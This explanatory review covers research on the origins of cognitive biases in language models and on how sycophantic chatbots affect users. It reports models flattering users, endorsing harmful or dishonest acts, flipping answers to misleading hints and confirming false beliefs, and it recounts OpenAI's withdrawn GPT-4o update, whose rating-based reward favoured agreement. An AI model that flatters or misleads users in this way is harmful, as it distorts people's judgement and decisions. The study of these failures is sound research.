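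A model that applies principles has itself learned from human text, and it may apply them unevenly. Li describes research from 2024 in which chatbots could identify principles such as human dignity in straightforward cases but failed in ambiguous ones that required understanding intentions and causes. In another study from that year, models expressed a coherent set of values only after the researchers gave them a personality to adopt. Models have improved much since then, but the sensitivity to wording that Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 suggests that a principle alone may not produce consistent advice.

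When a second model uses the principles to choose between answers for training, optimisation amplifies its remaining bias as it would a rater's. In the example about muscle and fat, suppose a principle against flattery cuts the preference for agreement from the raters' 60% to 52%. Optimisation at strength 5 then raises the chatbot's rate of agreement from 50% to about 60%, instead of 88%, so the principle removes most of the increase but not all of it.

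To test for this kind of error, developers can give the guided model the same pair of answers thousands of times, changing only the wording or the user's stated opinion, and measure how often its choice changes. This would be difficult with raters. Developers can then rewrite the principle and repeat the test. The test will detect only the biases that someone thought to look for, and people still have to decide which changes in wording shouldn't affect the choice.

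## Where the biases of today's models come from

A written principle can correct an error that raters make, but it may do little about one that a model learned elsewhere. A model's errors could come from the human text behind its base model, from instruction tuning or from preference training. Training might also produce errors that people don't make at all. Developers need to know the source to choose a fix. If models get the framing effect from human text, most of it may remain even with better raters. If it first appears during alignment tuning, a different tuning method might avoid it.

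### Base and tuned models in 2023

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with tuned versions on three biases that psychologists had long studied in people. One was the certainty effect. People tend to choose a 20% chance of \$4,000 over a 25% chance of \$3,000, but a guaranteed \$3,000 over an 80% chance of \$4,000. The second choice is the first with both chances multiplied by four, so by the usual standard of rational choice a person should choose the same prize both times.

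Another was belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. The last was the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more attractive.

For each bias, the researchers measured how much more often a model gave the answer the bias favours when the question contained the trigger than when it did not. A model that gave that answer to 90% of questions with the trigger and 70% of those without it scored 0.20.

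| Model | Training after the base model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and preference training | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
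| Mistral | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base model on these two biases, but results for the decoy effect were more mixed. The certainty effect also grew sharply between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003, when OpenAI added preference training. But OpenAI did not publish full details of how it trained either model, so something else may also have changed.

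A bias score near zero can mean that a model reasons well or that it isn't really answering the question. In the decoy test, the GPT-3 base model nearly always chose the last option. The tuned GPT models were more biased on the logic problems but also more accurate. This makes some sense, because a model has to connect the argument with information it learned about diamonds before that information can bias its answer.

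To see whether base models just needed help with the format, the researchers first gave them unrelated examples, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. Most still showed little bias. But Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what its tuned version scored without examples. Mistral's base model seems to have already had the tendency and needed only examples of how to answer. The 2023 experiments therefore left open whether tuning creates biases or brings out ones the base model already has.

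### Swapping the instruction data

Three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, later took up that question in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had tuned them on different data. OLMo's instruction data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants. T5's instruction data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

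The researchers tuned both base models on each of the two datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. The seed changes the order of the training examples and some of the starting values. They tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases, scoring each from −1 to 1. A positive score meant the model shifted in the same direction as the human bias.

After instruction training, the models' biases mostly resembled those of models with the same base, rather than those of models trained on the same data. On the framing effect, for example, OLMo averaged 0.52 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.47 after Flan, while T5 averaged 0.13 and 0.11.

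Across all 32 biases, two models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than two with different bases. Sharing instruction data brought models only 4% closer. Six models that other teams had tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same grouping.

This grouping is real but loose, because chance had a large effect on some biases. On the endowment effect, in which people value something more because they own it, three copies of T5 trained on Flan that differed only in their random seed scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51. The researchers also used a form of tuning that takes less compute and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their versions of T5 averaged 0.11 for framing, whereas the original Flan-T5 scored 0.44. Across all the biases, the correlation between their versions and the originals was 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo.

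Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining. Their experiment doesn't show that the biases come from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The tuned models also didn't always make the same errors as people. On belief bias for valid arguments, the original tuned OLMo scored −0.32, the opposite of the human tendency, while Flan-T5 scored 0.50.

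The experiment also did not show the biases in the base models. On the three measures reported for base models, all six scores were between −0.03 and 0.09. The researchers therefore assume that pretraining leaves a "latent bias" that appears in a model's answers only after tuning.

### Giving in to hints

Experiments on a different group of errors point towards tuning. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. They used seven kinds of cue, including:

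- a remark from the user that the answer is C, when it is not;
- an irrelevant fact or argument that points to a wrong answer;
- worked examples with wrong answers;
- a fabricated earlier reply, in which the assistant has already chosen a wrong answer.

The researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. They counted a flip when the model, given the cue, switched to the wrong answer the cue pointed to. They tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave the base and tuned versions identical prompts.

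In four families, the base model flipped only 0.2 to 3.9% as many times as the tuned one. These counts exaggerate the difference because the base models answered far fewer questions correctly to begin with, so they had fewer chances to flip. Mistral's base model, for example, had 1,437 chances, and its tuned version had 11,290. The rates below, calculated from the paper's counts, adjust for this.

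| Family | Base model flipped | Tuned model flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 24% |

The gap remains very large in the first four families. Tuning seems to have made the models more sensitive to everything in the prompt, including things they should have ignored. Most of the cues were not instructions, so the gap is hard to explain as a side effect of teaching models to do what users say. When the worked examples had wrong answers, Llama's base model flipped on 2 of 777 questions, and its tuned version on 1,091 of 2,048.

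Tuning reduced the errors in Qwen. Qwen's developers had used earlier chatbots to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the exception, though they could not test it. If they are right, a base model can pick up habits from tuned models as well as from human text before anyone tunes it.

In these experiments, the researchers also tested whether the base models had a hidden version of the bias. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers showed each base model the questions on which its tuned version had either changed its answer or kept it, and checked whether the base model's activations distinguished the two groups. Because the questions on which the answer changed might simply be harder, they repeated the check without the cues and subtracted that result from the first.

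The cues improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four base models that rarely flipped, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tuned models scored 0.20 to 0.31 above guessing, although that figure does not subtract the effect of question difficulty. In base models, the user's suggested answer improved the score most, by 0.17, while five other cues averaged 0.03. For most of these cues, then, there is little sign of a latent bias that tuning could bring out.

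### Which stage of tuning

Most comparisons of base and finished models cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. OLMo 2 is more informative because its developers released a version from each stage. They first tuned it on instructions, then trained it on preferences between answers, and finally used reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check.

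Gupta and colleagues tested all of these versions and found that instruction tuning produced the largest change. Of the questions the model could answer without a cue, the base model flipped on 5.3% and the instruction-tuned version flipped on 57.7%. After instruction tuning, the activations that separated flips from firm answers were already similar to those in the finished model.

This result comes from one small model, but it is evidence against blaming raters' choices in particular, because the model became highly suggestible before it learned from any preferences. The example answers in instruction tuning still involve human judgement, but nobody has shown that they contain the same errors. An assistant trained on thousands of conversations in which the user's remarks were relevant may learn to treat every remark as relevant, even if no example followed a misleading hint.

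Preference training can still amplify a bias, as Shapira and colleagues found for sycophancy. In their formula for weak optimisation, the change is largest when a model starts out agreeing about half the time. Instruction tuning could therefore make the amplification larger by moving a model from rarely following a hint to following it about half the time.

### Errors that people do not make

Comparing models with people is the most direct test of whether models copy human biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave both the same dilemmas. The first of their four studies used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, and in those the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13, such as whether to allow assisted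 suicide, set the benefits of an action against a moral rule.

In the moral dilemmas, the models exaggerated a human error called omission bias, which is the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, whose bias in judging competence from faces appeared larger than people's.

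In the second study, with 474 people, most models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A model with this bias might tell the heart patient "no" when asked "Should I have the operation?" and also when asked "Should I cancel it?" In a third study, with 491 people, Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

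According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot had a strong omission bias and a strong tendency to say "no", while the base model and Centaur had neither.

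Centaur was trained to match human behaviour, yet it did not acquire the chatbot's errors. The chatbot was trained to give what people consider a good answer from an assistant. Fitting a model to the choices people make can therefore have very different results from fitting it to the answers they approve of. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, and the chatbot had been through both instruction tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

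Other work also suggests that models did not copy their bias towards "no" from people. People tend to answer "yes" to yes-no questions whatever the truth, according to *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models leaned towards "no" whether that answer meant agreeing or disagreeing. When researchers replaced the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model.

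### What a "no" consists of

A chatbot that tends to answer "no" may have learned to reject whatever a user proposes because developers reward caution. It may instead favor the word "no" itself, or its position in the list of options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million trials.

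Huang's method changes one feature of a question at a time. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether it approves of cancelling an operation and, separately, whether it opposes cancelling it. A model in favour of cancelling should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Printing "no" before "yes" in half of the trials shows how much the order of the options affects the answers. Replacing both words with neutral labels such as A and B shows whether the model still tends to approve or reject without those words.

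Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest bias on the ordinary test. When "yes" was listed first, the model endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often if endorsing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". The word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for the other 21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting a course of action. Its tendency to answer "no" therefore came almost entirely from the wording and order of the answer options, which is hard to explain as learned caution.

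GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, had the opposite problem. With its reasoning effort set to none, it scored −0.08 on the ordinary test, not clearly different from zero. But when Huang used neutral labels and balanced everything else, the model leaned towards the approving answer by 0.42, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible lean. The ordinary test alone would have ranked Luna among the least biased models.

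These findings also cast doubt on some earlier comparisons between models and people. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift models' moral answers. They conclude that previous claims about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. A researcher who uses only one format may mistake an effect of the labels for a moral view.

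When Huang let the models write their decisions in their own words and had another model classify them, the results were much closer to the models' ratings of each option on a numerical scale, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This is fairly reassuring for the heart patient, who will usually get a paragraph of advice instead of one word, but less so for companies that use models to approve or reject things automatically. Even with free text, Zhang and colleagues found that describing a probability as a loss often changed models' advice.

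### Larger and more recent models

Many of the experiments on origins used small or old models, so their results may not apply to current systems. Making models larger does not seem to eliminate the biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested eight kinds of bias, including anchoring and framing, and found responses consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. A model size above 32 billion parameters reduced the bias in 39.5% of cases. More detailed prompts reduced most biases by up to 14.9%, but worsened one by up to 8.8%.

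Training a model to reason may matter more than making it larger. In the gambling experiments by Ge and colleagues, reasoning models were insensitive to the gain or loss wording that strongly affected conversational models. Huang's results are less consistent. Claude Opus 5 reacted to words, positions and labels with reasoning off, but these effects were all small at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6-Luna leaned towards approval at every setting. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias of this kind, and the newest models were not consistently the least biased.

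Reasoning also changes what experiments on the origins of bias can show. Gupta and colleagues made their models answer with a single letter, without reasoning. In a pilot test that allowed reasoning, the pattern of activations linked to flipping was much weaker and mostly different. A reasoning model might follow a hint for other reasons, or notice the hint and reject it. The large effect of instruction tuning in OLMo 2 is therefore good evidence about small models answering without reasoning, but only suggestive about the most capable models.

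### Why the studies seem to disagree

In the swapped-data experiment, Itzhak and colleagues asked in 2025 why two tuned models have different biases, and found that the base model explains more of the difference than the instruction data does. In the hint experiment, Gupta and colleagues asked why a tuned model is more biased than its own base model. Tuning can cause nearly all of that increase even if the base model determines where it occurs.

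Suppose base models A and B both score zero for the framing effect, and after tuning on either of two datasets, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1. You could predict a tuned model's score from its base model alone, and knowing the dataset would not help, even though the effect appeared only after tuning. OLMo and T5 came close to this pattern on framing, though the researchers do not report what the two base models scored.

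Different kinds of error may also come from different stages of training. A model can show belief bias only if it knows something about the world, and it acquires most of that knowledge in pretraining. Following a user's hint or sticking to an earlier answer attributed to it requires the model to treat the prompt as a conversation in which both parties' remarks matter, and models learn to do that mainly in tuning.

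The framing effect could come from pretraining or from tuning. A model might have read thousands of passages in which people respond to "10% mortality" with alarm, or it might have learned in tuning that users who mention deaths want a cautious answer. The swapped-data experiment gives some evidence that differences in the framing effect come from the base model, but it did not include preference training. None of the stage-by-stage tests covered framing.

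Overall, the evidence is against the simplest version of the copying explanation, in which models learn raters' errors. Large increases in bias appeared after instruction tuning alone, and some of the resulting errors were absent in people or went in the opposite direction. But human error is probably still one source among several, since Mistral's base model showed the certainty effect once it had seen the format, and chatbots exaggerated an omission bias that people do have. How much human error contributes likely varies from bias to bias.

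### Editing a model's activations

If a bias has an identifiable pattern inside a model, developers may be able to remove it without settling where it came from. The usual method takes the average activations when the model makes the error and subtracts the average when it does not. The difference is a direction, $v$. While the model is answering, the developer replaces its activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

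where $\alpha$ sets how strong the edit is. If the direction really carries the bias, the edit should correct errors and leave good answers alone.

Gupta and colleagues found a separate direction for each kind of hint. For each tuned model, they chose an edit that kept at least 90% of its correct answers correct. These edits repaired between 7% (Llama) and 20% (Qwen) of the flips, while edits of the same strength in a random direction repaired under 5%. On questions without a hint, the models still gave the right answer 94 to 98% of the time. The directions therefore affect answers, but most of the errors remained after the edits.

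The directions for different hints overlapped considerably in Qwen but hardly at all in Llama. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggested answer and a fabricated earlier answer pointed slightly away from each other, even though both hints act as anchors. Hints that look alike can therefore work differently inside a model, and a developer who corrects one bias can't assume that this also corrects similar ones.

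In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on two much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They grouped biases into four families: judgement errors such as anchoring, sensitivity to how information appears, social stereotypes, and habits such as choosing the first option. Editing reduced the bias score by 26 to 32%, which looks better than the results for hints, but the learned directions were only 1.6% better than random ones. A direction from one family also worked about as well on another.

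Any strong enough disturbance probably breaks up a regular pattern of answers. The side effects support this. Llama's score on 25 tests of general ability fell by less than a percentage point, but the edit for judgement errors lowered Qwen's by 19 points.

Huang and colleagues' search for such directions first produced a detector that identified biased prompts with over 99% accuracy, but only because the unbiased prompts all began with an instruction to think carefully. They then added similar instructions to both groups of prompts, encouraging a mental shortcut in one and questioning it in the other. The new detector was 97.8% accurate, but it may be detecting which advice the model received rather than a bias.

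In the same experiments, telling a model to avoid a bias greatly reduced its tendency to choose the first option but made judgement errors slightly worse. A developer who tells an AI medical assistant to ignore irrelevant numbers may therefore make anchoring worse.

Activation editing also requires knowing which answers are errors. This is easy for a multiple-choice question with a known answer, but not for a case like the heart patient who refuses surgery because of the pain it would cause next month.

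### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out where a bias comes from, researchers would need to vary each stage of training separately while keeping the architecture the same. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections of text and tuning all the versions identically, but judged it too expensive. A smaller version of the experiment might be affordable and could go further.

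For the framing effect, it could work as follows:

1. Prepare two collections of text. One is ordinary, and in the other researchers have removed or rewritten passages in which people respond differently to equivalent wordings.
2. Pretrain three models on each collection with different random seeds, which gives six base models. With only one model per collection, chance could account for any difference.
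3. Tune every base model on two sets of instructions, one with answers that change with the wording and one with answers that do not. This gives 12 models.
4. Train each of those on two sets of preferences, one from raters who favour the survival wording and one from raters who do not. This gives 24 finished models.
5. Test all the models from every stage, and a group of people, on the same decisions. Use free text and neutral labels as well as "yes" and "no", and show the base models the format first.

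If changing the training text shrinks the framing effect regardless of later training, human writing is an important source of the bias. If the effect depends mainly on the instructions or the raters, developers know which data to improve. These influences might also combine. Biased raters, for example, might matter only when a model has already learned the bias from text. Comparing the 24 models would reveal such a combination, but comparing one base model with one chatbot could not.

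Researchers could then vary how biased the raters are, for example by using three groups in which 50%, 60% and 73% prefer the survival wording. The models' preference for that wording should rise at the same rate if they copy raters, and faster if optimisation amplifies the bias. If the models still favour one wording when the text, the instructions and the raters are all neutral between the two, the bias comes from the training method, and collecting better human judgements would not remove it.

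## What happens to people when AI gives them what they want

An AI with no framing effect, omission bias or bias toward answering "no" could still serve people badly by doing what they ask. How much this matters depends on how often what people want differs from what would be good for them. If the two rarely differ, deference does little harm and protects people from an AI's mistakes about them, but if they often differ, an assistant that pleases its users may leave many of them worse off.

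Researchers can measure whether people like an answer much more easily than whether it does them good. If an assistant praises the heart patient for cancelling the operation, the patient may rate the conversation highly and still be glad of it a month later. To show that the praise did harm, researchers would have to follow many such patients for years and compare them with similar patients who had used a less agreeable assistant. The main experiments on chatbots last between a few minutes and three weeks and mostly measure opinions, intentions and moods.

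### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers for sycophancy, which it defined more broadly than agreement with a false belief. For example, if a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that the user did what was right for them, the model flatters the user while contradicting them.

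The researchers gave the models 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, along with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. A third set contained 6,560 statements that mentioned harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a clear side.

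The paper's summary reports that, overall, models affirmed users 49% more than people did, meaning 49 percentage points more. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear side. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* described a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the reader's point of view, which sounds like a ratio. Increasing 39% by a ratio of 49% would give only 58%.

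The Reddit posts confirm that the 49 is a difference in percentage points, because the human figure there was 0%, and 49% more than zero is still zero. According to Stanford University (2026), the 49 covers the requests for advice and the Reddit posts together, and it lies between their separate gaps of 48 and 51 points.

These percentages leave out the many answers that took no clear side. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists the counts for each model. Adding them up gives a different picture of the requests for advice:

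| | Endorsed the user's action | Rejected it | Took no clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| The 11 models together | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as people did and rejected what users had done about a sixth as often. A user who was in the wrong would therefore rarely learn this from them.

The human answers came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments, and a user's own friends might be gentler. The human figure of 0% on the Reddit posts also results from how the researchers chose the posts, and a second group of people would probably side with some of the posters. Cheng and colleagues checked other baselines, including the judgements of paid online workers, and still found the models too agreeable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

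### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

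Participants who received the flattering replies felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. On a seven-point scale, willingness to repair the relationship was 1.45 points (28%) and 1.03 points (21%) lower in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points (10%) lower in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

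The participants nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated its quality 9 to 15% higher, trusted its source 6 to 9% more in the experiments where the paper gives percentages, and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Many called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

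These experiments measured people's views right after a single reply or conversation, so they do not show whether anyone's relationship suffered. In the imagined disputes, there is some reason to think the flattered participants judged worse, because they had moved away from a widely shared verdict. The real conflicts were chosen to be ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that talked them out of apologising could have helped them.

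The comparison also exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, so some of the gap may come from people accepting unfair criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and explain that people often interpreted neutral replies as agreement.

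### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, supplied the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot, which they made by having one model remove any validating language from another's answers. In their longest experiment, 1,364 people either used no AI or talked to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where bad advice could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

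By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent as much time with others as before and felt no less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points for people with the neutral chatbot. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction.

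This is better evidence of harm than a rating of one conversation, because it concerns people's lives outside the chat. But the drop was about a fifth of a point, the researchers planned the measure as exploratory, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect would grow or fade. General emotional well-being did not differ between the chatbots.

In a separate experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Those with an agreeable chatbot were no more likely than a neutral comparison group to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's perspective. The experiment does not directly repeat Cheng and colleagues' test of willingness to apologise, but it suggests that part of their effect came from the critical replies.

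PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain and raised their opinion of themselves. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect on attitudes. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the rise in self-regard after three weeks of personal advice and found almost none when people compared themselves with the average person. Both results could be right, because the conversations covered different subjects.

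### What people choose when they can compare

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots, without labels, and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

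The choice fits poorly with what people say they want. Ibrahim and colleagues asked another group what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, and people said that emotional support and reassurance about their strengths mattered much less from an AI than from someone close to them. A developer who asked people in advance what they wanted might therefore build a different assistant than a developer who counted their choices afterwards. Nearly half of the participants also chose against the agreeable chatbot, so any single style would disappoint many people.

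Hall and Hart found a similar conflict between enjoyment and thought in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. According to Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or one with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

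The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that people were getting agreement without asking for it. But Hall and Hart's experiment covers only one conversation, and a long reply does not show that someone reached a better decision. The experiment is good evidence of a gap between what people enjoy and what makes them think, though it doesn't show that enjoying the conversation hurt anyone.

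### Where support helps

Feeling understood is valuable in itself. In Ibrahim and colleagues' second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. The agreeable chatbot's users rated its emotional support clearly higher, but both groups rated the practical advice about the same. Reassurance may be exactly what someone needs if they have already made a sound decision and are frightened.

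Studies of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, also give mixed results. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports both effects in the same users. Fears of addiction may go further than the evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

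People can also recognise flattery and distrust it. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. When the chatbot both changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them, they grew more sceptical and found the exchange less genuine. This limits how much open flattery developers can use, but quiet agreement may be harder to notice.

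A chatbot can please people while challenging them. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports two experiments in which 1,035 Americans discussed a political position they held strongly with a chatbot that disagreed. One version was blunt. Another hedged its objections and acknowledged the other view, and a third also asked questions and paraphrased what the person had said. People who talked to the third version became less extreme in their views, less hostile to opponents, and more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

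Small changes can reduce harmful agreement, too. Lee mentions a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut answers that supported delusions by 73.8%. These results don't show how much support is too much. Sinan Aral's group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete, and is testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy.

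### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI learned from a product already in use that immediate approval differs from lasting satisfaction. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised bad ideas and endorsed almost anything they told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* said that developers had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users'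 ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

Before release, the update scored well on standard tests, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release did not include one for sycophancy, and the company released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is the best-documented case in which user approval may have helped make a widely used chatbot worse. However, OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. If the reward based on users' ratings did contribute, the episode fits the amplification that Shapira and colleagues described.

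The episode provides less evidence about harm, because it lasted only days and OpenAI reported no measurements of how users fared. It also complicates the idea that people want flattery, because users approved of individual answers but objected to the assistant's overall behavior. Their complaints were also a preference, and OpenAI acted on it when it withdrew the update.

### Approval in real conversations

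Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues, examined conversations people were already having with Claude, rather than recruiting participants and choosing their topics as experiments do. An automated system classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to identify exchanges that could lead a person to form false beliefs about reality, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm someone's belief that others were persecuting them, declare a partner "toxic" after hearing only one side of the story, or write an entire message for the user to send to that partner.

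Severe cases were rare. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters than when they asked for technical help.

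These figures are the closest we have to an answer on how often this happens. They suggest that most requests to a chatbot carry little risk of this kind, which supports generally doing what people ask. But a system with hundreds of millions of users could still affect a great many people. The figures count risky conversations rather than injured people, because the researchers saw only the chats and not what happened afterwards.

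The researchers separately examined conversations that users had rated. Users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more than average. Approval fell below average when the chat contained signs, such as expressions of regret, that a person had actually acted against their own values or judgement. It stayed high when people had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it.

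Developers who train on ratings could learn from delayed ratings when people send a message they regret, because those people can report the mistake later. People who have come to believe a false story have no regret to report, so waiting would not fix their ratings unless they discovered the truth in the meantime. The users who chose to leave a rating may also differ from those who didn't, so the pattern might not hold for everyone.

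### What people click on and what they say they want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, have been giving people what they seem to want for longer. They usually rely on revealed preference, treating clicks, replies and viewing time as signs of what a person values. Researchers can therefore use social media to test whether people's words are a better guide to what they value than their behaviour is.

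*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and others, compared the feed that Twitter's algorithm chose to maximise engagement with a feed of the most recent posts by people each user followed. In February 2023, about 800 Twitter users rated posts from both versions of their own feed, saying whether they wanted to see each post and how it made them feel.

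Overall, people slightly preferred the posts the algorithm had chosen, but they did not prefer its choice of political posts. Of the political posts it picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants also said the algorithm's political posts left them feeling worse about their political opponents.

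The researchers then ranked the same posts by whether users had said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts that they already agreed with. An agreeable chatbot can pose a similar risk. The audit sampled each person's feed at a single moment and recorded only their immediate feelings. It clearly shows a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want, and it gives some evidence of slight emotional harm, but it cannot show whether that harm lasts.

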